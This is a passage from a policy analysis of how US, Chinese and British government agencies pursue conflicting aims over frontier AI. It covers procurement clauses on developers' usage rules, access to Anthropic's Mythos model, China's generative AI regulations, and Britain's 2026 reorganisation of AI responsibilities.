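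The memos leave agencies to choose the model and the contract route, and to judge how risky a use is. Chief AI officers make the risk judgement, but existing law generally does not provide for such officials, so the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write their network into law. Until Congress does, a later administration could weaken the role by issuing another memo.

### What the adoption figures measure

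The best public evidence on adoption comes from agencies' AI inventories. Brookings compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025, studied federal job listings, OMB memos and public comments, and interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69 percent more than in 2024 and about five times the 710 reported in 2023.

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses each |
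|---|---|---|
| Large (15,000 or more staff) | 13 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 5 |

Large agencies accounted for 76 percent of the total, up from 69 percent a year earlier, and five of them accounted for more than half. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with available information were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Contractors had helped build 72 percent of those that were fully deployed, so most working systems depend on at least one outside company.

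These figures count inventory entries, and a chatbot for 50,000 employees can be a single entry. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages, sometimes more than once, while others left them out. OMB clarified its reporting instructions in 2024 and 2025, which probably accounts for part of the growth. The Pentagon and some intelligence agencies don't have to report. The inventories also cover every kind of AI, so they cannot show how many agencies use a frontier model.

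OMB can write the rules, but it evidently has trouble getting complete answers about many of the riskiest AI systems. For more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025, agencies left out some of the risk-management information that OMB had explicitly required. These gaps do not prove that an agency skipped a test, but they are evidence that OMB's control is uneven.

### Buying Claude and waiting for Mythos

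FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Energy Department first bought Claude in 2024 and that the department's top technology official said in 2026 that "everybody wants" it. The article also cites federal records showing that the FCC ordered Claude twice, in May and July, through the reseller Carahsoft. The orders are stronger evidence than the official's remark, but they do not show how many FCC staff used the model.

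An administration official had made a similar claim to Axios in April, saying that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). The official explained this by saying that the Energy Department did not care about the dispute over military use. That fits the department's mission, although "every agency" was surely an exaggeration. A second official in the same report accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win support in government.

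Claude was on general sale, so after Lin's injunction a civilian agency could order it without asking the White House. But Anthropic chose who could have Mythos. In April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed officials that OMB was working with developers and the intelligence agencies on safeguards before "potentially releasing" a modified version to agencies. An official cautioned that this work did not give agencies access to anything (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*, 2026).

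On 21 April Axios reported that some agencies were already using Mythos but CISA lacked access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do but had not included it among the first 40 or so organisations to receive it. By the end of the month, according to Axios, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the supply chain risk designation and adopt Mythos. Six weeks later, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were still waiting for clear instructions.

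CISA gained full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, still without clear White House guidance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). On 11 June, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials were still considering whether CISA should use the model to scan other agencies' networks. Either CISA got the model before the White House had finished deciding, or the discussions were about a wider use than CISA's initial one.

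Missing guidance matters more in government than it might in a company. Technologists told Brookings that White House directives, under both Biden and Trump, had given them cover to try new things. Without instructions, officials can easily justify waiting, but they may face personal consequences if they adopt a model that the president later denounces. After February, they had reason to fear this with Anthropic's models.

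The White House's silence has several possible explanations. Officials may have been cautious about a model that could attack computer systems. They may also have disagreed with each other. In June, Axios reported a deepening clash between Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Bessent's critics thought the Treasury had become too involved, and his allies thought Cairncross was too slow. The lawsuits gave officials another reason to write nothing down. The government was arguing in court that Mythos's maker was a security risk, so instructions for adopting the model would have been awkward evidence, and Lin later cited the government's use of the model against it. No public account establishes which reason mattered most.

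A state with one set of aims might have kept Mythos from most agencies for a while, but it would probably have given CISA early access, because CISA's job was to help the other agencies defend themselves.

### GSA's clause and developers' usage rules

On 6 March, two days after Anthropic received notice of its designation, GSA released a draft contract clause for AI suppliers. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that agencies can order from. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" as background to the draft.

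GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies". If a developer's commercial terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would take precedence.

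The ban on refusals did not require developers to retrain a model or alter its weights. Developers can restrict a model through written usage rules, through separate filters that screen requests and answers, or by training the model itself to refuse. The draft would have overridden the written rules and probably many of the filters, but left trained refusals largely unaffected. It would therefore have favoured developers who build their limits into the model over those who rely on contracts.

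The draft also defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA. Read literally, this definition treated the state as a single actor, so a company selling to one agency would have granted its licence to all of them. But the last paragraph let the two sides revise the licence in individual orders, so an agency that wanted a model badly enough could have accepted the developer's limits.

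Industry objected quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the draft would undermine its own objectives and the president's wider AI policy. GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

On 17 June GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register. It removed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and the ban on refusals, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* notes. The new licence covered only the model's "commercially available features", and only for the work described in the contract or order. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) called this much improved but advised developers to watch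 how broadly each order describes the work.

That advice matters because the second draft still took precedence over conflicting commercial terms. The draft did not clearly settle whether an order prevailed if it described a use that the developer's rules prohibited. The agency could argue that it did, and the developer could reply that a use it forbids to every customer is not a commercially available feature.

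After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation at the end of September. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, which will require another round of comments.

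| | March draft | June draft | Clause issued in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions | Government purchases of AI, including AI in document tools |
| Political content | Neutral model; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | Neutral model; that example removed | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
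| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Supplier's duty over others' AI | Responsible for the developer's compliance | "Due diligence" over developers and operators | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |

Neither of Will's October articles on the clause describes a return to the March licence or the ban on refusals. The experts quoted in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) worried about other provisions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could interpret in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an agency might still use the accuracy requirement to pressure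 a vendor, but with less room to do so than under earlier drafts.

The right to suspend use at any time also gives agencies a good deal of power. An agency that dislikes what a developer's model refuses to do cannot force the model to answer, but it can stop using the model without waiting for a performance problem.

### One developer on several routes

If a developer's rules prohibit using its model to track people's political opinions online, but an agency believes it has a lawful reason to do so, the outcome depends on how the agency buys the model.

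| Route | Who signs with the government | What happens to the developer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's own contract | Usually the developer | The two sides negotiate, and either can walk away |
| Reseller order on commercial terms | The reseller | The rule normally comes with the product, and the reseller cannot waive it |
| GSA contract under the March draft | Developer or reseller | The clause overrides the rule, unless the order says otherwise |
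| GSA contract under the June draft | Developer or reseller | The rule survives unless the order covers the tracking, and then the two sides may disagree |
| Pentagon contract | Developer or another contractor | The "any lawful use" term overrides the rule |

When an agency buys through a reseller, the company that signs the contract does not control the model. The FCC, for example, gets Claude under a contract with Carahsoft, which could not itself change the model if Claude refused a request. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that many suppliers cannot make a developer change its standard terms or disclose how it configured a model. Yet the June draft required suppliers to certify within 30 days whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws.

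The Coalition represents companies that sell to the government and naturally want less liability, but it is right that a reseller cannot keep a promise that only the developer can fulfil. The final clause reduces this problem by passing obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

### Whether central buying gives the state leverage

A small agency with five uses of AI has little bargaining power and may have nobody who can judge a developer's claims. GSA can negotiate one price and one set of terms for all agencies, and a developer that refuses risks losing many customers at once. Brookings considers OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating software prices across agencies, helpful for this reason.

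The history of the clause suggests that this leverage works better for some terms than others. GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals in just over three months, but the June draft still gave the government ownership of its data and prohibited suppliers from training models on it. Almost every agency wants its data protected, but far fewer civilian agencies had reason to want a developer's limits on weapons or surveillance removed, so GSA had less support for that demand.

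Industry pressure clearly contributed to GSA's retreat, though other causes may have too, since a court had by then blocked the president's order and the White House wanted Mythos. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but objected to the duties placed on developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Large companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints in August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A central clause lets suppliers oppose a single text together instead of fighting 41 agencies' contracts one at a time.

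Central terms also leave agencies many choices. GSA's clause does not specify which model an agency must buy, and it does not cover contracts that other agencies write under their own rules. Larger agencies can build their own tools, as the State Department did with State Chat. If spending followed the same pattern as the inventories, five large agencies could provide more than half of the bargaining power, even if the others did not join them. But the inventories contain no prices, so the pattern of spending may be quite different.

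Leverage also depends on whether the buyer has an alternative. In April 2026 Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to selected organisations, and a larger order from GSA would not necessarily have persuaded it to widen access. Agencies buying Anthropic's ordinary Claude models could turn to several competitors, so a joint threat to buy elsewhere was more credible.

Buying through one office also means that a mistake affects more agencies. When GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform in February, every agency that relied on the platform lost them at once. Separate contracts offered little protection that week because most agencies were obeying the president anyway. Those contracts mattered more after the injunction, when the FCC could order Claude through a reseller without waiting for GSA or the White House to agree on a policy.

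## Ministries in China and Britain

The American disputes over AI took place under a constitution that deliberately divides power. China has a single ruling party and no independent courts, and a British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can abolish a department within days. If officials in those two countries also pursue conflicting aims over AI, the US Constitution cannot be the main reason governments behave as several actors.

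### Fragmented authoritarianism

In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published a study of how China's government made decisions about energy. They described a strong party-state whose ministries and provinces nevertheless bargained constantly. The China scholar Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard traces the name for this combination, "fragmented authoritarianism", to their book.

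Much of the bargaining follows from rules about rank. A Chinese ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. A local energy bureau answers both to the ministry above it and to the local government that pays its staff. A large project therefore needs the consent of many offices that cannot command one another, and any one of them can block it. They can take a disagreement to a shared superior, but for a ministry and a province that means the government's top leaders, who have little time, so officials usually do better to make a deal first.

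Allison's Model III starts from individual officials and what each stands to gain. According to *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism*, Lieberthal and Oksenberg started from the structure of authority, while David Lampton put more weight on the bargaining itself. In the structural account, officials would have to bargain even if they cared nothing for their own budgets.

Lieberthal set out the theory's limits in a 1992 chapter, *The "Fragmented Authoritarianism" Model and Its Limitations*. Most of the research behind the theory concerned economic decisions, and there was less reason to expect bargaining over propaganda or the appointment of officials. Generative AI involves both economic decisions and propaganda, because ministries want to promote the industry and the Communist Party wants to control the text it produces.

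Brødsgaard's rival term, "integrated fragmentation", emphasises what holds the parts together, above all the Party's control over senior appointments. A provincial leader who hopes for a post in Beijing has a good reason not to defy the Party. Xi Jinping has moved much authority from ministries to Party commissions, and *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines how far policymaking under Xi has departed from the theory. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, is a product of this shift. It also serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, which gives it more standing than an ordinary ministry.

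### From one agency's draft to seven signatures

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI services such as chatbots. Seven bodies issued the final version, dated 10 July. The six new signatories were the economic planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023). The rules took effect on 15 August and were China's first binding regulation on generative AI, according to a guest article for the Future of Privacy Forum.

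| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same services, but not research or products that the public cannot use |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
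| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, for example by retraining, and report to the authorities |
| Users' identities | Providers must check them | No such duty |
| User profiling | Not allowed on the basis of what users type | No such ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fines |

The changes to accuracy and training data mattered most. No developer could guarantee that a language model's answers would all be true, so the draft would have left every chatbot in breach. A company can meet a duty to take effective measures. Duan and colleagues describe the final rules as more tolerant of immature services.

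The law firm Cooley (2023) also highlights the provisions on identity and profiling. The identity provision changed less than it seems to, because China's cybersecurity law already required many online services to verify their users' identities. The profiling provision helped companies but disadvantaged their users.

The rules still required output to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needed a security assessment. The industrial provisions were softened while the political ones mostly survived, as one would expect from the limits Lieberthal placed on the theory.

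The new signatories probably had some influence on this. The final text gives "equal importance to development and security" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), and development is the job of the planning, science and industry ministries. It also encourages work on chips and shared computing power, over which the Cyberspace Administration had little authority. But the police and the broadcasting regulator signed too, and they had no obvious reason to want a gentler rule.

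The signatures alone are weak evidence, because the Cyberspace Administration often publishes a draft by itself and adds partners later. Its rules on recommendation algorithms went from one issuing body to four, and its rules on synthetic media from one to three. Public comments are another possible explanation. Duan and colleagues say the revisions responded to them, and companies had many reasons to object.

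The Party leadership may also have influenced the outcome. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft came out, the Politburo called for attention to developing general AI and building an environment for innovation, while guarding against risks. A regulator attached to a Party commission could hardly have ignored that. The ministries may then have used the Politburo's words to ask for changes they already wanted. No public record shows which ministry asked for which change, so the evidence that they bargained comes from comparing two texts and knowing what each signatory does. It is much less direct than the memos and emails behind the American cases.

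### Local subsidies and central warnings

A dispute over OpenClaw in March 2026 offers better evidence because officials in different places acted publicly. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer. This makes it useful, but a mistaken or hijacked agent could leak or delete anything the user can access.

On 7 March, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to support OpenClaw, and the high-tech zone in the city of Wuxi followed two days later (Caixin Global, 2026). Longgang proposed up to 2 million yuan for projects and up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies with a single owner. Caixin calls the larger sum seed funding, while Fortune (2026) calls it a grant. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry.

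The local governments did this despite repeated security warnings from central agencies, as KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports. On 14 March Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the developer Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed the program for visitors for free. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* adds that the authorities had reportedly warned government agencies and state-owned companies not to install it on work devices.

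Each office's position follows from its duties. A district leader needs new companies and investment, and would share the credit for a local success. A central security agency would take much of the blame if an agent leaked state data, but would get little credit for a new company in Longgang.

Subsidising a private company is compatible, however, with keeping the same software off an official's computer. China Policy found no unified central policy and thought that Beijing was tacitly allowing local experiments. Chinese leaders have often let a few places try something before deciding on a national rule, so Beijing may have permitted what looks like defiance. Both measures were also drafts, which Beijing could have stopped.

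The official use of similar agents is harder to dismiss. The city website Shenzhen Government Online describes a digital employee, nicknamed the "Government Lobster", that works on the government's external network. Its supplier said that existing cloud security protected it and that departments across the country were asking for such products. This may be the kind of controlled installation that the warnings were meant to encourage. But Shenzhen would have had little reason to advertise it if central agencies had objected to all government use of such agents.

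China's decisions about foreign chips are a weaker example. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers were told to block Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Shortly before, there had been reports that Beijing would allow some purchases. By the end of the month three large companies had approval to buy more than 400,000 of the chips, according to anonymous sources in a news report on LexisNexis.

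None of these reports names a ministry that wanted the chips and another that opposed them, though an analyst who expects divided ministries could see customs, the industry ministry and the planners working against each other. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* interprets the policy as one government weighing two aims. The government let a few important developers buy the chips and limited other imports to protect demand for Chinese ones. A single decision-maker might also have held back approval to get better terms from Washington or Nvidia. The reversals alone don't show which explanation is right.

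### What British auditors found

Britain is much better documented, because auditors and members of Parliament publish what they find. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (March 2024) examined who was responsible for AI in public services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on national AI policy, while the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates departments, led on the government's own use of AI.

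The two departments were drafting a strategy for adopting AI, but the draft did not say which of them was responsible for it. Their committees were largely separate, and an earlier group meant to oversee delivery across government had closed in March 2022. Of the 87 public bodies that answered the auditors' survey, 37 percent had deployed AI, but only 21 percent had a strategy for it. Some bodies did not know where to get a definitive answer on which guidance applied to them.

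Ministers responded by moving the Cabinet Office's digital teams into DSIT in 2024. This made DSIT something like a lead agency for AI, but did not give it the power to make others follow. In its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, the Committee of Public Accounts, a group of members of Parliament who examine public spending, welcomed the move but said it was "seriously concerned whether DSIT has sufficient leverage" over the rest of the public sector. The committee had some evidence for this. Public bodies had published only 33 records on a government website where they could explain how they used algorithms, and nobody was systematically collecting the lessons of pilot projects.

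DSIT and the Cabinet Office still shared responsibility for purchasing. The committee wanted them to explain how a new framework for buying AI would use the government's spending power. They first promised it for January 2026 and then for September, according to Beyond The Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, also told the committee in May that replacing contractors with permanent specialists would depend on controls held by the Treasury and the Cabinet Office (quoted in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

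In *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in February, the DSIT minister Ian Murray said that no single compulsory system counted every AI tool in use. The American inventories have serious gaps, but they produce a total that outsiders can question.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

DSIT was the digital centre for about two years. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explained that technology was not a separate sector of the economy, so other departments should take over DSIT's work. The table shows the main British bodies that deal with frontier models after the change.

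| Body | Minister or department in charge | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office; DSIT until July | Tests frontier models by agreement with developers |
| Cabinet Office | Prime minister | AI strategy and adoption across the civil service; houses a new AI Taskforce |
| GCHQ | Foreign secretary | Signals intelligence; decides on its own use of AI |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Part of GCHQ | Advises government and companies on cyber defence |
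| Ministry of Defence | Defence secretary | Buys, tests and approves AI for the armed forces |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Culture secretary | Builds shared digital services |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Business secretary | Science and emerging technology; AI in the wider economy |

The defence ministry already had a separate role before the reorganisation. Under its own policy on dependable AI, published in 2024, senior people inside the ministry are responsible for the risks. Even if the institute has tested a model for dangerous abilities, the ministry would still have to approve it before a commander could rely on it. GCHQ discloses little about what it buys, so outsiders cannot tell whether it and the armed forces negotiate with developers together or separately.

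The new arrangement again put adoption policy and the people who build the tools in different departments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that the digital service and the government's AI incubator went to the culture department, and that the business department would oversee AI adoption and preparedness. The Cabinet Office announced that it would lead on adoption across the civil service, so the business department would presumably oversee adoption in the wider economy. Ball calls AI policy the most fragmented part of the reorganisation. The digital service's early success had depended on the Cabinet Office's power to force reluctant departments to cooperate, and the culture department has much less political weight.

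Burnham also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet, but it was unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee from day to day. A consultant told Ball that little would get done before September or October. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, warned that the departments taking on DSIT's work might lack the capacity for it (Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026)). On 6 August, two weeks after the official announcement, Onwurah said ministers had still not confirmed press reports about where DSIT's teams would go (Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026)).

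Burnham's reorganisation is good evidence for Krasner's view of a leader's power, since no department could stop it. But the confusion afterwards fits Imbrie's condition that agencies matter more when officials carry out decisions. There is also a reasonable case for the reorganisation, because the Committee of Public Accounts had doubted DSIT's leverage and the Cabinet Office has more. Keeping the digital service there too would have strengthened that case.

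By October several offices could act together. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with the institute, the cyber centre and the culture department, said that two pilots using frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. It also promised joint work on responding to accidents involving AI agents. A joint press release proves little about how well the four work together, but the pilots had produced something that departments could use.

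### Whether the British institute is closer to the security agencies

Britain's AI Security Institute does roughly the same job as CAISI, the testing unit in the US Commerce Department. Transformer argues that the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI does and works with partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI.

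Money helps the British institute. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would put its budget at a little under $90 million a year, and more than three times CAISI's staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This is decent evidence of the institute's skill, but weaker evidence that it is more skilled than CAISI, which may report its findings privately.

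The claim seems right about influence and personal ties, but it is doubtful about joint testing, because CAISI also works with national security agencies, including the NSA. The clearer difference is that American officials fought over whether an intelligence body should take over CAISI's work, while no public account describes GCHQ trying to take over the British institute.

One reason may be that the British offices have less to fight over. The cyber centre is already part of GCHQ, so the intelligence service has its own defensive experts and does not need the institute's. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and relies on developers' goodwill. It also does not decide which models the government may use or sell abroad, so other offices have less reason to want control of it.

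Britain also depends on decisions in Washington. In October the Cabinet Office said that the institute was testing the newest models after work with developers "and the US Government". The Commerce Department's June order had covered foreign nationals everywhere, so as written it included British testers. Close relations with GCHQ could not have restored access to a model that the American government had told its developer to withhold.

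Transformer's comparison also predates the July reorganisation, which moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a letter to Burnham at the end of November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)). The page carrying the letter still described the institute as part of DSIT.

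### Who settles a dispute, and who learns of it

Both countries have stronger central control than the United States, but they use it differently.

| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | The Party chooses ministers and provincial leaders, and its commissions can direct ministries | The prime minister chooses ministers and can reorganise departments |
| Settling disputes | Bargaining between offices, then a shared superior or a Party commission | Talks between officials and ministers, then a cabinet committee or the prime minister |
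| What the public learns | Draft and final rules, but rarely which ministry wanted what | Audits, hearings and ministers' answers, but not current cabinet papers or most intelligence work |

British ministers can argue in private but must support the cabinet's decision in public or resign. This rule makes open quarrels rarer than in Washington, where the commerce secretary and a Pentagon under secretary contradicted each other about Anthropic, but it does not reduce the underlying disagreements. Parliament's auditors found the split between DSIT and the Cabinet Office by asking who was responsible for a strategy, although no minister had complained about it.

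In China the equivalent rule is stricter and the auditors' role is missing, at least in public. An outsider might see a final text with seven signatures and never learn whether the ministries argued over it for months or agreed quickly. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism grew out of unusual access to Chinese officials in the 1980s, which few foreign researchers have now. Ministries may be fighting over AI more than outsiders can document, or Xi's commissions may have removed much of the conflict.

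Party control can also fail to settle a question because nobody has brought it to the Party. The OpenClaw measures came from a district several levels below Beijing, which central leaders could easily have overruled. They had not done so by mid-March, which may mean that they approved or that the matter had not reached them. Krasner raised the same possibility about American presidents.

British secrecy matters most where GCHQ's missions conflict. If a frontier model finds a flaw in software that both hospitals and a foreign ministry use, GCHQ runs the procedure for deciding whether to disclose it. According to GCHQ's 2018 account, experts from the intelligence agencies and the cyber centre consider the flaw first, and a board usually led by someone from the cyber centre handles the harder cases. The foreign secretary can make the final decision. The Treasury and the Commerce Department have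 permanent seats on the American board, but GCHQ's board includes other departments only when it thinks it needs them. The health department may therefore have no say in a decision about software its own hospitals use.

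## Governance proposals that assume one state

Ministries in China and Britain pursue conflicting aims over AI even though their constitutions are very unlike the American one, so a proposal cannot avoid the problem by addressing a different government. The table lists five common proposals for making frontier models safer, and the idea that developers can use their own rules to restrain governments. Each depends on the state being able to do something as a single actor.

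| Proposal | What the state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Safety terms through government purchasing | Ask for the same terms in every contract that matters |
| A single licensing or pre-release review body | Reach a decision that all its other offices respect |
| Faster adoption by government | Turn each agency's gains into better decisions by the whole |
| Deterrence between states | Threaten, attack and hold back on one leader's orders |
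| Agreements between states | Make promises that its armed forces and agencies keep |
| Developers' usage rules | Stay bound everywhere by what one office signed |

The state can fail to act as one in three ways. Sometimes nobody can make commitments on its behalf, because the official who makes a promise does not control the department that must keep it. Sometimes agencies act inconsistently although each is acting within its authority, as when the Commerce Department's June order took Mythos 5 from the NSA's red teams. And sometimes the regulator is also a customer. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, while the agency's analysts want early access to them.

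Better coordination could help with broken promises and inconsistent agencies, but the government would still be a customer of the companies it regulates. A perfectly united government would also have no independent office left to object.

### Safety terms through purchasing

David Rubenstein's law review article *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) gives a careful version of the purchasing proposal. He argued that procurement law could act as a checkpoint for the AI that federal agencies buy, and that government spending could push the market towards more ethical products. The proposal can work only if agencies want roughly the same terms and attach them to most of their spending.

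Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, put the Pentagon's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90 percent. If the Pentagon accounts for 80 percent of the spending, a safety clause that only civilian agencies adopt would be backed by a fifth of the government's AI buying power.

In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to remove a developer's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause would have overridden developers' limits in many civilian contracts too. Buying power can weaken safeguards as easily as strengthen them, depending on what the largest buyer wants.

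A modest version of the proposal is still workable. All three versions of the administration's clause included protections for government data, which almost every agency wants. Agencies might agree just as easily on requiring prompt notice of security failures, or on seeing a developer's test results before they buy. Advocates would then have to persuade the Pentagon separately.

Even if the government acted as a single buyer, the hope that federal contracts will set safety standards for everyone might not be met. Developers can make a separate version for government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave the public product unchanged.

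### A single licensing body

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence if a company broke safety standards. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller scheme of safety standards, reporting duties and possible licences for the most capable models.

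A licence is useful to a developer only if other offices accept it, and in 2026 no American office could issue an approval that the others had to accept. Even a reportedly favourable test by Commerce's own staff did not keep Fable 5 online in June. A new licensing body that left other agencies' powers unchanged would add another office that could block a developer.

Licensing schemes in other fields also tend to exempt part of the state. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies the designs of civil aircraft, but the armed forces judge the safety of their own aircraft. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI licensing body would probably face the same exemption, and would then have no authority over the agencies most likely to use a model for spying or attack.

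Congress could fix much of this by making a licence binding on other agencies. The law would list the orders they could no longer issue against a licensed model without new evidence of danger. That would probably make the proposal workable for civilian releases, but it would also weaken the protection that overlapping powers give against one agency's mistakes. If the licensing body missed something serious, another agency would have to prove its case before it could act. Officials probably overrated the danger that Amazon reported in June, but they might be right about a future one.

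The choice of agency also matters, even when agencies agree with each other. A body inside the NSA could be tempted to trade approval for access, while one inside Commerce would belong to a department that promotes the industry.

### Faster adoption as a safety measure

Vaintrob gives three reasons for the US government to adopt AI sooner. A government that falls far behind the private sector may be unable to respond to dangers that AI creates. Companies that use AI well could outgrow democratic oversight. Agencies that wait may end up rushing to adopt AI during a crisis, when they have the least time to test it.

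The essay also warns that careless adoption could make the government dependent on its suppliers or lead it to deploy unsafe systems. It therefore favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and letting one agency reuse another's security authorisation.

Of the five proposals, this one comes closest to treating the state as many actors. Vaintrob says there is "no universal lever" that sets the pace of adoption across the federal government, and names the agencies that should be prioritised, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Bureau of Industry and Security. She also warns that power within the government could shift towards whichever bodies master AI first. She anticipates the conflict between regulator and customer, and briefly suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of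 officials who regulate it.

The remaining unitary assumption is that more capable agencies add up to a more capable government. Vaintrob imagines the Bureau of Industry and Security using AI to monitor compliance with export controls. With better tools, the bureau might have sent its June letter to Anthropic even faster, but it would have been no more likely to spare the NSA's red teams unless somebody had also told it that those teams depended on the model. Agencies can each become better at their own jobs and still interfere with each other, perhaps more often, because they can act more quickly.

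The essay's two warning scenarios also describe the government as a whole. In one it becomes largely ineffective, and in the other it adopts AI hastily after a shock. The US government came close to showing both patterns at once in 2026, when the Pentagon was rushing to adopt new frontier models while a depleted CISA waited for Mythos. One of Vaintrob's remedies is to have standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow. This suits such an uneven government well if someone decides which agency gets them first.

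The proposal is sound with that change. Its advocates need to specify which agency should adopt which tool, and which other agencies the tool will affect.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, makes more allowance for divided authority. Xavier asks public bodies to map who is responsible for what among developers and the offices that deploy a model, own the policy, or handle security, law and audit. Xavier warns that adoption swings between too little use and uncontrolled experiments when senior officials' responsibilities stay vague.

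The framework also includes "if-then" triggers, which automatically impose stricter controls or a suspension if a model gains a certain ability or causes a certain kind of incident. This works well inside one ministry. But two bodies may set different triggers for the same model, much as two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security applied the test for high-impact AI differently. Xavier's map of roles would show who owns each trigger, but another rule would have to settle which trigger applies to a system that both bodies share.

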